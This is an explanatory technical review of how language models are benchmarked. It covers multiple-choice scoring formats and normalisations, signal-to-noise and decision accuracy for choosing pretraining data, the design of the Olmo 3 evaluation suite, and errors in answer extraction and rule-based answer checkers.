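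Cloze scoring can't handle an option such as "none of the above", because it scores each option without showing the model the others. The lettered format avoids that problem but requires the model to match each letter to its option. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this skill symbol binding. A model with this skill gives the same answer when the evaluator reorders the options. Solved examples in the prompt improved the skill in every model tested. According to *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026), base models typically need such examples to answer with letters, while cloze scoring works without them. The hybrid format shows the model all the options but doesn't require it to answer with a letter.

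Spacing matters too, because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each label in the list, so that the label is the same token as the letter that follows "Answer:".

### From log-likelihoods to a score

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "carbon dioxide", and a model gives it a log-likelihood of −4.2 but gives "oxygen" −3.0. These correspond to probabilities of about 1.5% and 5.0%, so oxygen has the higher raw score. Raw scores tend to favour short answers because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters corrects for this. "Carbon dioxide" has 14 characters and scores −0.30, while "oxygen" has 6 and scores −0.50, so carbon dioxide now has the higher score.

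Length is not the only reason a correct answer can have a low probability. Several wordings of the same answer may compete for probability when the test lists only one of them, as *Surface Form Competition* (2021) points out. Some phrases are also rare in any context, such as "whirlpool bath" compared with "bathtub". Scoring by pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. If ℓ(a) is the log-likelihood of answer a after the question, the three scores are:

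- none: s(a) = ℓ(a)
- per character: s(a) = ℓ(a) / number of characters in a
- PMI: s(a) = ℓ(a) − log P(a), where P(a) is the answer's probability without the question, for example after "Answer:" alone.

If the log-likelihoods without the question were −9.0 for "carbon dioxide" and −6.5 for "oxygen", the PMI scores would be 4.8 and 3.5, so "carbon dioxide" would again score higher.

Some evaluators divide by tokens or bytes instead. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project on multilingual training data, divides by tokens, which is reasonable because all its models share a tokenizer. But token counts introduce their own bias. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "only" in two and keeps "even" whole, so a per-token comparison of the two words partly reflects the split. Byte counts don't depend on the tokenizer, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation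 of Language Models* (2024) explains, and *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses them for base models.

Gu and colleagues compared four normalisations on 15 models and ten tests. They chose PMI for three tests whose answers contain unusual phrases, and dividing by the number of characters for five others, including MMLU. They left scores unadjusted on BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no". Dividing by characters gave some models slightly better scores there, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a normalisation is better.

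The evaluator then turns the normalised scores into a result for the question, using one of three metrics:

- accuracy: 1 if the correct answer has the highest s, otherwise 0
- conditional probability: exp(s of the correct answer) / sum of exp(s) over all the options
- answer probability: exp(s of the correct answer).

In the example, with raw scores and only these two options, accuracy is 0, conditional probability is 0.23 and answer probability is 0.015. Suppose more training raises the log-likelihood of "carbon dioxide" to −3.2 and leaves "oxygen" unchanged. Accuracy is still 0, but conditional probability rises to 0.45 and answer probability to 0.041. The probability metrics can therefore show progress when accuracy does not change. If they are computed from normalised scores, however, they are no longer true probabilities. With PMI, the answer probability in the example would be about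 122. Bits per byte, which the Olmo 3 team used, is closely related to the per-character score of the correct answer.

### Two set-ups, two opposite rankings

With so many combinations available, a developer comparing training data needs to know which one to trust. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, a study from the University of Oslo, tested 26 models of 2 billion parameters. Each had trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models shared an architecture and differed only in their training text, which came either from the web or from machine translation of English. The researchers scored 11 checkpoints of each model, using 80 tasks in all, and varied eight choices:

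- the number of solved examples (none or five)
- the prompt wording (one, the average over several, or the best of several)
- the rescaling of scores before averaging, for instance so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1
- the average (over all tasks, or over categories of tasks first)
- the format
- the normalisation
- the metric
- for written answers, whether the software always takes the most probable token or samples.

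In one comparison, six Norwegian models trained on different corpora took the same tests under two set-ups. Both used five solved examples and the best of several wordings. One combined cloze questions, raw scores and accuracy, while the other combined lettered questions, per-character scores and answer probability. The set-ups also rescaled and averaged the tasks differently. They ranked 3 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order and 12 in the opposite order, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.6. The model trained on the web corpus MADLAD-400 came first under the cloze set-up and last under the lettered one, while the models trained on the two machine-translated corpora moved from the bottom to the top.

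The format may explain part of this reversal. Answer probability measures only the probability a model gives the correct letter, regardless of what it gives the others. A small model that had learned to produce a letter after "Answer:" would outscore one that hadn't, even if both were guessing.

### Three measures of a useful set-up

Nobody knows the true ranking of the six corpora, so Qian and colleagues judged set-ups by three properties of the scores. *FineWeb2* had defined these properties to help choose tests.

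- **Monotonicity** is the rank correlation between a model's training tokens and its score, averaged over models. It is 1 if scores rise at every checkpoint.
- **Non-randomness** is the best final score minus the chance score, divided by the noise. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's last five scores, averaged over models.
- **Ranking consistency** is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. It leaves out the early part of training, when rankings are very unstable.

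To compare two options, the researchers took pairs of set-ups that differed only in that choice and counted how often each option did better. An option's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won, averaged over the three measures. They then repeated the analysis on checkpoints of three larger models: OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

| Option | Win rate, 2B models | Win rate, larger models |
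|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered | 20% | 38% |
| Single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |

For the 2B models, giving five solved examples beat giving none in 70% of comparisons, and per-character normalisation did slightly better, at 55%. Whether scores were averaged over tasks or categories made little difference (56% against 44%), and no rescaling method was clearly best. On written answers, which the study compared only in Norwegian, sampling did better in 64% of comparisons.

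Picking the best option for each choice separately gives cloze questions with five examples, the best of several wordings, per-character normalisation and answer probability. Task scores are rescaled so that chance is zero, then averaged with equal weight. This set-up ranked 6th of the 264 available in all four languages, so a developer can make each choice separately without losing much.

The recipe only partly carries over to larger models. Lettered questions won 2% of their comparisons on monotonicity with the 2B models and 30% with the larger ones. On ranking consistency, their share rose from 33% to 71%. For Norwegian, the hybrid format did best with the larger models. The correlation between the set-ups' overall scores at the two scales was 0.66 for Finnish but only 0.30 for Norwegian. The top set-ups stayed much the same, while those in the middle changed order. These shifts are suggestive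 at most, because there were only three larger models, which also differ in architecture and training data.

Answer probability has an advantage partly because the study sets its chance level at zero when measuring non-randomness, so the whole score counts as a gain over chance. This hardly matters for the 2B models, where answer probability also won 92% of comparisons on each of the other two measures. For the larger models it won only 44% on monotonicity and 52% on ranking consistency, so its overall lead there depends on non-randomness. Qian and colleagues identify a similar effect from taking the best score across several wordings, which raises scores even for a model that is guessing.

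They also acknowledge the more basic limit that an informative signal may not be a valid measure of quality. A set-up can do well on all three measures while testing a narrow ability or missing differences in the data that matter later. The evidence on formats is also limited, because only the Finnish and Norwegian tests came in more than one format.

### When letters work better

The 2B models had probably been trained on too little text to learn the lettered format. Gu and colleagues tested an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU throughout its training. Its lettered accuracy stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, four times what the Oslo models were trained on, while its cloze accuracy was already informative. After that, lettered accuracy rose and cloze accuracy levelled off.

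The same pattern appears across finished base models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 8 weakest of the 15 models scored near chance with letters but above chance with cloze. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze, so cloze scoring substantially understated its ability.

Published scores have often mixed the two formats. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used cloze, and 78.6% in Meta's own report, which used letters. Both results were labeled "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% on the leaderboard, about the same as Llama 3 8B, but was 11 points behind it with letters. Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the better result. This is fairer to each model, but two models' scores may then come from different formats.

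The better format also depends on the test. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, without solved examples. Their average accuracies on six of the eight tests were:

| Test | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
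| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

Many questions in the first three tests make sense only if the reader can see the options, as in "Which of the following...?". HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, which is close to what a model does in pretraining. The gap was in the same direction for nearly all the models. Solved examples helped most in the format that suited the test less, but even ten often failed to close the gap.

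Lee and colleagues also argue that the better format varies from question to question. A small classifier they trained to choose the format for each question beat the better fixed format by an average of 6 to 7 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. But the classifier's inputs include the index of the answer, so it may have learned to choose whichever format favours that position. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, one model of 0.6 billion parameters rose from 52.9% to 81.2%, a suspiciously large gain from a change of format. The differences between tests don't depend on the classifier and are much better supported.

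### The same fact in different formats

A model may fail a question because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve the fact in the question's format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. It counted a format as learned once the model reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts when asked in that format.

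| Format | When the model learned it |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence or filling in a blank | 70,000 training steps |
| Open question | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice with labelled options | 99,000 steps |
| Picking the wrong answer | 868,000 steps |
| Judging a statement true or false | Context extension, after midtraining |

Pretraining took roughly 1.4 million steps and 6 trillion tokens, so 99,000 steps is about 420 billion tokens. The earlier OLMo model began to answer with letters near that point.

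If a model stored a single copy of each fact for all uses, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned. But in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that Elhelo and colleagues could test, the fact did not appear in the new format by the expected checkpoint. Stricter and looser definitions of reliable retrieval gave similar figures.

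The order can be different when a model already knows the formats. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models that could already follow instructions. All eight learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, whereas OLMo 3 learned to make true-or-false judgements last, probably because it had to learn both the facts and how to judge statements.

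A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of fictional countries. The statement-only copy was trained on sentences such as "The capital of A is B", while the other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and short entries. Both copies were then trained on the same new capitals, all given as statements. Both could complete "The capital of X is" more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that was in neither copy's training data, the statement-only copy was right 0% of the time and the other copy 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help.

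Practice with the forms helped even when its content was false. When the early training paired every country with the wrong capital, the model still retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals from the list entry. If pretraining works the same way, a model trained on many question-and-answer pages could outscore one that learned the same facts equally well from other text, because it has had more practice with the test's format.

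## Choosing benchmarks that guide pretraining decisions

Developers who choose pretraining data by comparing small models, as the Olmo 3 team did, rarely find out whether they chose well, because hardly anyone also trains a large model on the rejected data. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this at a modest scale in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets with three random seeds. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors to train. The researchers could then check how often comparing small models led to the right choice of data for a 1-billion-parameter model.

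### Decision accuracy

Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of datasets that small models rank in the same order as large ones. Suppose three datasets give these benchmark scores:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 56 |
| B | 39 | 58 |
| C | 36 | 50 |

The small models rank A first, B second and C third. The large models rank B above A, but the order of the other two pairs is the same, so decision accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. Guessing would give 50% on average. A team relying on the small models would choose A and lose two points compared with choosing B. Decision accuracy counts all wrongly ordered pairs equally, although choosing C over B would have lost eight points.

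When datasets were ranked by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests with cloze scoring, about 80% of pairs were in the correct order. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 were wrong. That is good accuracy for the compute, since a 150-million-parameter run uses only about 2% as much as a 1-billion-parameter run. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size.

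The main alternative to ranking models of one size is to fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts a large model's score from the scores of several smaller ones. In principle, this can identify a dataset that gives worse scores in small models but better scores in large ones. But none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than ranking for the same compute. The curves of two datasets often crossed, though it was hard to distinguish real crossings from noise.

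The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is less than sevenfold, while the Olmo 3 team went from 30 million to 32 billion, a factor of about a thousand. The 80% figure may not hold over so large a jump, and it varies greatly by benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, gave reliable decisions with 100,000 times less compute than the target run. Decisions based on BoolQ were little better than guesses until the models used almost as much compute as the target.

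### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to identify the useful benchmarks in advance. A benchmark is useful for this purpose if the differences between models are large compared with the random movement of one model's score. They define:

- signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over models trained on different data with similar compute
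- noise = standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints / mean of those scores
- signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise.

Suppose models trained on different datasets score between 30 and 42 on one test, with a mean of 36. The signal is the range divided by the mean, 12/36, or 0.33. If one model's last five checkpoints score 34, 35, 36, 37 and 38, their standard deviation is 1.6. Dividing that by the mean gives a noise of 0.044, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 7.6. On a second test, the models score between 48.5 and 51.5, with a mean of 50, and the standard deviation between checkpoints is 0.2. The signal is 0.06 and the noise is 0.004, so the ratio is 15. The second test is the better guide, even though the models' scores on it are closer together.

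This noise is separate from sampling error, which comes from the choice of questions. Measuring it takes little extra work because developers save checkpoints anyway. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 extra models with different starting values or data orders, and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

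The full study covers 30 benchmarks and several hundred models of 60 million to 32 billion parameters (375 according to the abstract, 465 according to the introduction). Signal alone and noise alone had little relation to decision accuracy, but their ratio correlated with it at R = 0.791. That figure may be slightly too high, because Heineman and colleagues compared more than 20 measures of spread and kept the one with the highest correlation, though many of the others gave similar results. The chosen measure also uses only the highest and lowest scores, so one terrible dataset can make a benchmark look good at separating the serious candidates.

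Noise by itself limits how accurately scaling laws can predict benchmark scores. When the team predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from those of smaller models, the error tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's score varied more between checkpoints (R = 0.653). If the final score varies by 2% between checkpoints, a prediction within 1% of it is partly luck.

Heineman and colleagues tested three remedies. The first is to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6%. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a model, using only six topics raised it by 5%. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but this is weak evidence because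 chance alone would put about seven there. Dropping subjects also narrows what the test covers, which a team should weigh against the gain.

The second remedy is to average the scores of several late checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, although most individual benchmarks changed by less than a point. It also reduced scaling-law error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. Averaging requires no extra training, so there is little reason to skip it.

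### Why bits per byte moves before accuracy

The third remedy, scoring in bits per byte, had the largest effect. The evaluator adds up −log₂ of the probability that the model gives each token of the reference answer, then divides by the answer's length in bytes.

Suppose a maths answer is 20 tokens and 80 bytes long. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the answer costs 20 bits, or 0.25 bits per byte, and the chance of writing it exactly is about one in a million. If further training raises each probability to 0.7, bits per byte falls by half, to 0.13. The chance of writing the answer is still under one in a thousand, so accuracy on a test of a few hundred such questions would probably stay at zero. At 0.9 per token, the chance is 12%, and accuracy seems to take off from nowhere. (A real model can also reach the right answer in other words, so the jump is usually less abrupt.)

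Heineman and colleagues compared bits per byte with each benchmark's usual measure, using models of 150 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual measure | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual measure | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
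| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and scaling-law error fell on 73%.

The study's decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same measure, so the 90% for MATH means that small models predict which large models will give the reference solutions a high probability, not which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested the harder version, in which a likelihood measure on small models had to predict the accuracy of large ones. Decision accuracy rose to about 80% for two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, but stayed close to guessing for MATH and GSM8K. The large models, at 1 billion parameters, solve so few maths problems that their accuracy ranking may be mostly noise. Bits per byte could therefore still be a good guide to the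 accuracy of even larger models, but neither study shows this.

Bits per byte also doesn't account for wrong answers, so it can improve even when a model raises the probability of a wrong option more than that of the correct one. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted which data was best about as well as the probability of the right one. Much of the signal at small scale may therefore reflect familiarity with the test's subject and style. Once their small runs used more than about a tenth of the target model's compute, accuracy and other measures that penalise wrong answers tended to lead to better decisions.

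### How Olmo 3's developers built their test suite

The Olmo 3 team, Ettinger and colleagues, applied these findings to their own decisions, starting with 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 open models. They grouped the benchmarks using Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the groups whose scores vary least when combined, so tests that rank models alike end up together. The team chose by hand where to stop merging, then moved some tests so that each group had one format. This produced six groups: science and technical multiple choice, other multiple choice, short written answers, maths, code, and filling gaps in code. Deliberately grouping tests partly by format strengthens the earlier worry that a cluster's label describes more than its scores measure. The grouping is still convenient for choosing data, because a change to the code data should show up in the code average.

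The team then built an easy suite for models under about 1 billion parameters. It uses the tests from the main suite that have reference answers and scores them in bits per byte. The team checked it on 25 small models and the 70 open models, which together span a ten-million-fold range of training compute. The easy suite showed differences between small models that scored at chance on the main suite's tests, while the largest models still had room to improve on the main suite.

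The 30-million-parameter experiments on data mixes used the easy suite, about five models per data source, and a separate formula for each test. The team capped repetition of any source at roughly four to seven times, because otherwise the search could produce a mix that needed far more text from a small, excellent source than was available.

To find noisy tests, Ettinger and colleagues compared the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model with ten outside models of similar compute. They made four changes:

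- They dropped BoolQ, because models kept switching between mostly "yes" and mostly "no".
- They took CruxEval, which asks for a program's input or output, out of the code average, where its noise would have swamped the other tests.
- They used full test sets where they had been using samples of 1,000 questions.
- On some code tests, they generated more attempts per problem.

The finished suite has 43 tests, more than four times as many as the suite for the previous Olmo model. The team held back four benchmarks until release: MMLU Pro for knowledge, DeepMind Math, LBPP for code and BBH for reasoning. Holding them back guards against tuning to the tests, but they are public, so they could still be in the training data.

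The held-out results partly support the development scores. Olmo 3 32B beat Marin 32B, another fully open model, on all four held-out benchmarks. But its lead in maths was 12.6 points on the development average (61.9 against 49.3) and only 2.9 on DeepMind Math, the held-out benchmark (29.6 against 26.7). The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored far above Gaperon 8B on the development maths average (54.7 against 16.9) but below it on DeepMind Math (23.7 against 34.1). Perhaps Gaperon's training data contained many problems like DeepMind Math's, or perhaps the Olmo team's maths data suited its development tests unusually well. One held-out benchmark per ability isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

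### Do base-model scores predict results after post-training?

Few people use a base model directly, so its scores matter mainly for predicting how the model will perform after post-training. The Olmo 3 team also tested candidate midtraining mixes by post-training the resulting models. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this was wise, though how well base scores predict post-trained performance depends a lot on which models are compared.

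Benchmark scores of base models seem least reliable for comparing checkpoints from a single run. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model called 801, describes briefly fine-tuning 23 checkpoints on the same data. The 13 earlier checkpoints got two passes over the data and the 10 later ones got one. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average base score stayed near 61, while the score after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. A team watching only the base score might have stopped the run or changed a recipe that was still working.

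The rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.80 in the earlier group and 0.44 in the later one. In the earlier group, the checkpoint with the best base score ranked third after fine-tuning and the sixth-best ranked first, but their fine-tuned scores differed by only 0.6 points, and each checkpoint was fine-tuned with a single seed. The later checkpoints' base scores were all within 1.2 points of one another, so they would be hard to rank even with a good measure. The steady rise during the plateau is therefore much stronger evidence than the changes in order.

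More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues gave checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model the same instruction fine-tuning. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored 2–3% lower on several tests than the 2.3-trillion-token one. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning destroys more of what the model learned. They did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may matter mostly for small models trained for very long.

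Ordinary perplexity can be misleading when comparing models of the same size. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, so lower is better. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each on three kinds of task. Across the 1,225 possible pairs, the variant with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning only 33–38% of the time, worse than guessing. The variant that scored higher on question-answering tests with supporting documents, given a few solved examples in the prompt, was better in 70–77% of pairs.

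The below-chance result is probably due to how the variants were trained. Some learned to fill in missing spans of text, which seems to have helped with fine-tuning but isn't what ordinary perplexity measures. Perplexity should be more reliable when a team compares datasets using the same training objective.

Between models from different developers, the choice of benchmark makes an enormous difference. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, compared ten base models with their developers' post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlations were:

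| Test of the base model | Rank correlation with the post-trained SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.39 |
| MBPP | 0.09 |
| CruxEval, predicting a program's output | 0.76 |
| RepoBench, completing code that depends on other files | 0.83 |
| Bits per byte on an agent's decisive action | 0.96 |

With ten models, a correlation as far from zero as HumanEval's arises by chance about one time in four, so the result shows no useful relation rather than a negative one. Saturation is part of the problem. The base models' MBPP scores ranged only from 67 to 86, while their post-trained versions ranged from 39 to 81 on SWE-bench Verified. CruxEval was one of the better predictors, although the Olmo 3 team removed it from its code average as too noisy. A noisy test of the right ability may be worth examining separately, even if it makes an average less reliable.

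Running the base models as agents would not have worked, because five of the six that Yu and colleagues tried, including the one whose post-trained version scored highest, solved no tasks. So they replayed successful attempts by stronger agents and ran the task's tests after each change to the code. The decisive action is the first one after which the tests pass. They then gave the base model everything before that action and measured its bits per byte on the action, leaving out the formatting of tool calls, which a base model may never have seen.

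The 0.96 comes from agent attempts on a different benchmark, DeepSWE, so it doesn't depend on having seen the target's tasks. But the ten models differ so widely in strength that even a flawed test can rank them well. Yu and colleagues audited APTBench, a multiple-choice test of agent skills for base models, and judged 43% of its software questions invalid, for example because two options were identical. Its average software score still had a rank correlation of 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues also gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning, and the final order matched the prediction. That helps rule out differences between developers' recipes as the explanation, but three models would match the predicted order by chance one time in six.

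A similar approach works for open-ended answers. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with post-trained results on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. They instead built 28,683 pairs of answers, one meeting every criterion and the other failing one to five, and measured how often the base model gave the better answer a higher probability. On complex instructions, this rate had a correlation of 0.91 with the post-trained models' scores. It also correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B would overtake the larger Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning.

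The most direct check is to fine-tune the finalists briefly and compare them. This broadly supported the base scores for model 801, which still ranked behind one rival and ahead of two others after all four received the same fine-tuning. The check also takes little compute compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning all 23 checkpoints of 801 took roughly 230 billion tokens, about 2% of the number used in pretraining. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a good score after fine-tuning can still mislead if reinforcement learning comes next, and recommends looking instead at the fine-tuned model's loss on held-out examples and at pass@64.

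## How answer formats and answer extraction distort scores

Once a model can follow instructions, evaluators usually let it write out its answer. Software must then find the answer in the text and check whether it matches the answer key. Errors at this stage can change a score by many points and often affect some models more than others.

### From response to score

Take the question "A jacket costs 80 euros. What does it cost after a 15% discount?", with 68 as the key. Grading takes five steps:

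1. The prompt gives the question and tells the model how to present its answer. Maths tests often ask for a box, a LaTeX command that frames the final result.
2. The model writes until it finishes or reaches the output limit.
3. An extraction rule picks out the answer, for example the contents of the last box.
4. Normalisation puts the answer and the key into a common form by removing spaces, currency names and the like, so "68.00 euros" becomes "68".
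5. An equality check compares the two as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

Two common extraction rules treat these invented responses very differently:

| Response | Strict rule: last box | Permissive rule: last number |
|---|---|---|
| "15% of 80 is 12, so it costs 68 euros." | Nothing found: 0 | 68: 1 |
| "It costs 68 euros, a saving of 12." | Nothing found: 0 | 12: 0 |
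| "80 − 12 = 68. But if the discount applies before tax, then" (output limit reached) | Nothing found: 0 | 68: 1 |
| "15% of 80 is 12", then a box containing "68 euros" | 68: 1 | 68: 1 |

The strict rule rejects two correct answers. The permissive rule recovers one of them, but it also credits a response that breaks off while still expressing doubt.

Under the strict rule, a model can also raise its score a lot by learning the expected ending. Suppose it solves 60 of 100 problems but boxes only 25 of its correct answers, so it scores 25%. After fine-tuning on examples that all end in a box, it could solve the same 60 problems and score 60%. Reinforcement learning can also teach the format.

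In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on counterexamples to false theorems. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55%, although the training data contained no MATH problems. The researchers attribute part of the gain to format, because the original model mostly failed to follow the answer template. On GSM8K, where the original model already followed the template, fine-tuning left the score almost unchanged (83% before, 82% after). Reinforcement learning then raised the MATH-500 score to 65% and the GSM8K score to 88%. The researchers still cite the full MATH-500 gain, from 13% to 65%, as evidence of better reasoning, which seems too generous.

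Published scoring rules contain many small choices of this kind. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) uses the last boxed answer and rejects ambiguous multiple answers on problems with an integer solution. If the software can't extract an answer, the response counts as wrong. A response that reaches the output limit can still score if it contains a final answer, but one that exhausts the model's context window can't. Another team could reasonably make any of these choices differently and get a different score from the same responses.

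### When two answers count as the same

*AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that whether two answers are equal depends on the question and the scoring criterion. 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, and "3 hours" is the same length of time as "180 minutes", but a program that compares expressions may reject both pairs. The fraction 12/36 equals 1/3, but is wrong if the question asks for the simplest form.

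Some evaluators use a language model to compare the answer with the key, so the prompt has to specify which differences in rounding and units to ignore. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) instructs the model to accept answers that agree after rounding to two decimal places, such as 2.909 and 32/11, and to treat 16 and 16 km as the same. These rules are sensible for many maths problems, but read literally, the rounding rule would also accept 0.004 when the key is 0.001.

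Grading software can even alter the answer key. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes this problem with Math-Verify, a widely used Hugging Face library that converts answers into mathematical expressions before comparing them. The Skywork team therefore first compared the unaltered key with the parsed answer as text, and used the library's mathematical comparison only if the two differed.

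### How often rule-based checkers are wrong

A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 in maths, so at most 1% of the answers they accept are wrong. Their average recall is 0.86 to 0.93 in maths but only 0.35 to 0.58 in general science.

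Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 responses to problems from four maths datasets and used GPT-4o to label them as right or wrong. When people judged 1,000 of the responses, their judgements agreed closely with GPT-4o's labels. The researchers then ran three common checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Recall, the share of correct answers that a checker marks as correct, fell to 0.78 on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1.

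Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the hard problems, whose answers tend to be difficult to compare. Lower recall for stronger models can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model solves 80% of problems and the checker's recall on its answers is 0.86, while another solves 75% and has a recall of 0.95. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the first model scores 69% and the second 71%.

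*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined rejected answers on a larger scale. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer, so none of these was rejected for lacking a box. Two language models then regraded them and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of those by hand and found only one mistake. They did not check for correct answers that the two models had missed, so the true number may be higher.

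The figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses, as the paper's abstract says. The model wrote more than a million responses, so the checker wrongly rejected fewer than 9% of them, roughly in line with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

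Citing the report on Tülu 3, an earlier open model, Gupta and Joshi say that the way answers are extracted can alone shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. The Olmo 3 team's MATH scores varied far less than that between repeated runs. Repeating a run would not reveal extraction errors, because the software makes the same mistakes each time.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the checkers directly, using rewritten answer keys instead of models' answers. Some rewrites, such as adding a full stop, can't change a key's meaning, so any rejection is an error and nobody has to judge the answer. Others deliberately made the answer wrong. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 keys and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

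| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math family | 95.2% |
| Three-stage check: text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Under the default setting, 93% of the failures involved spacing or punctuation, often a full stop or a line break after the answer. Removing a full stop is much easier for the software's maintainers than parsing difficult algebra.

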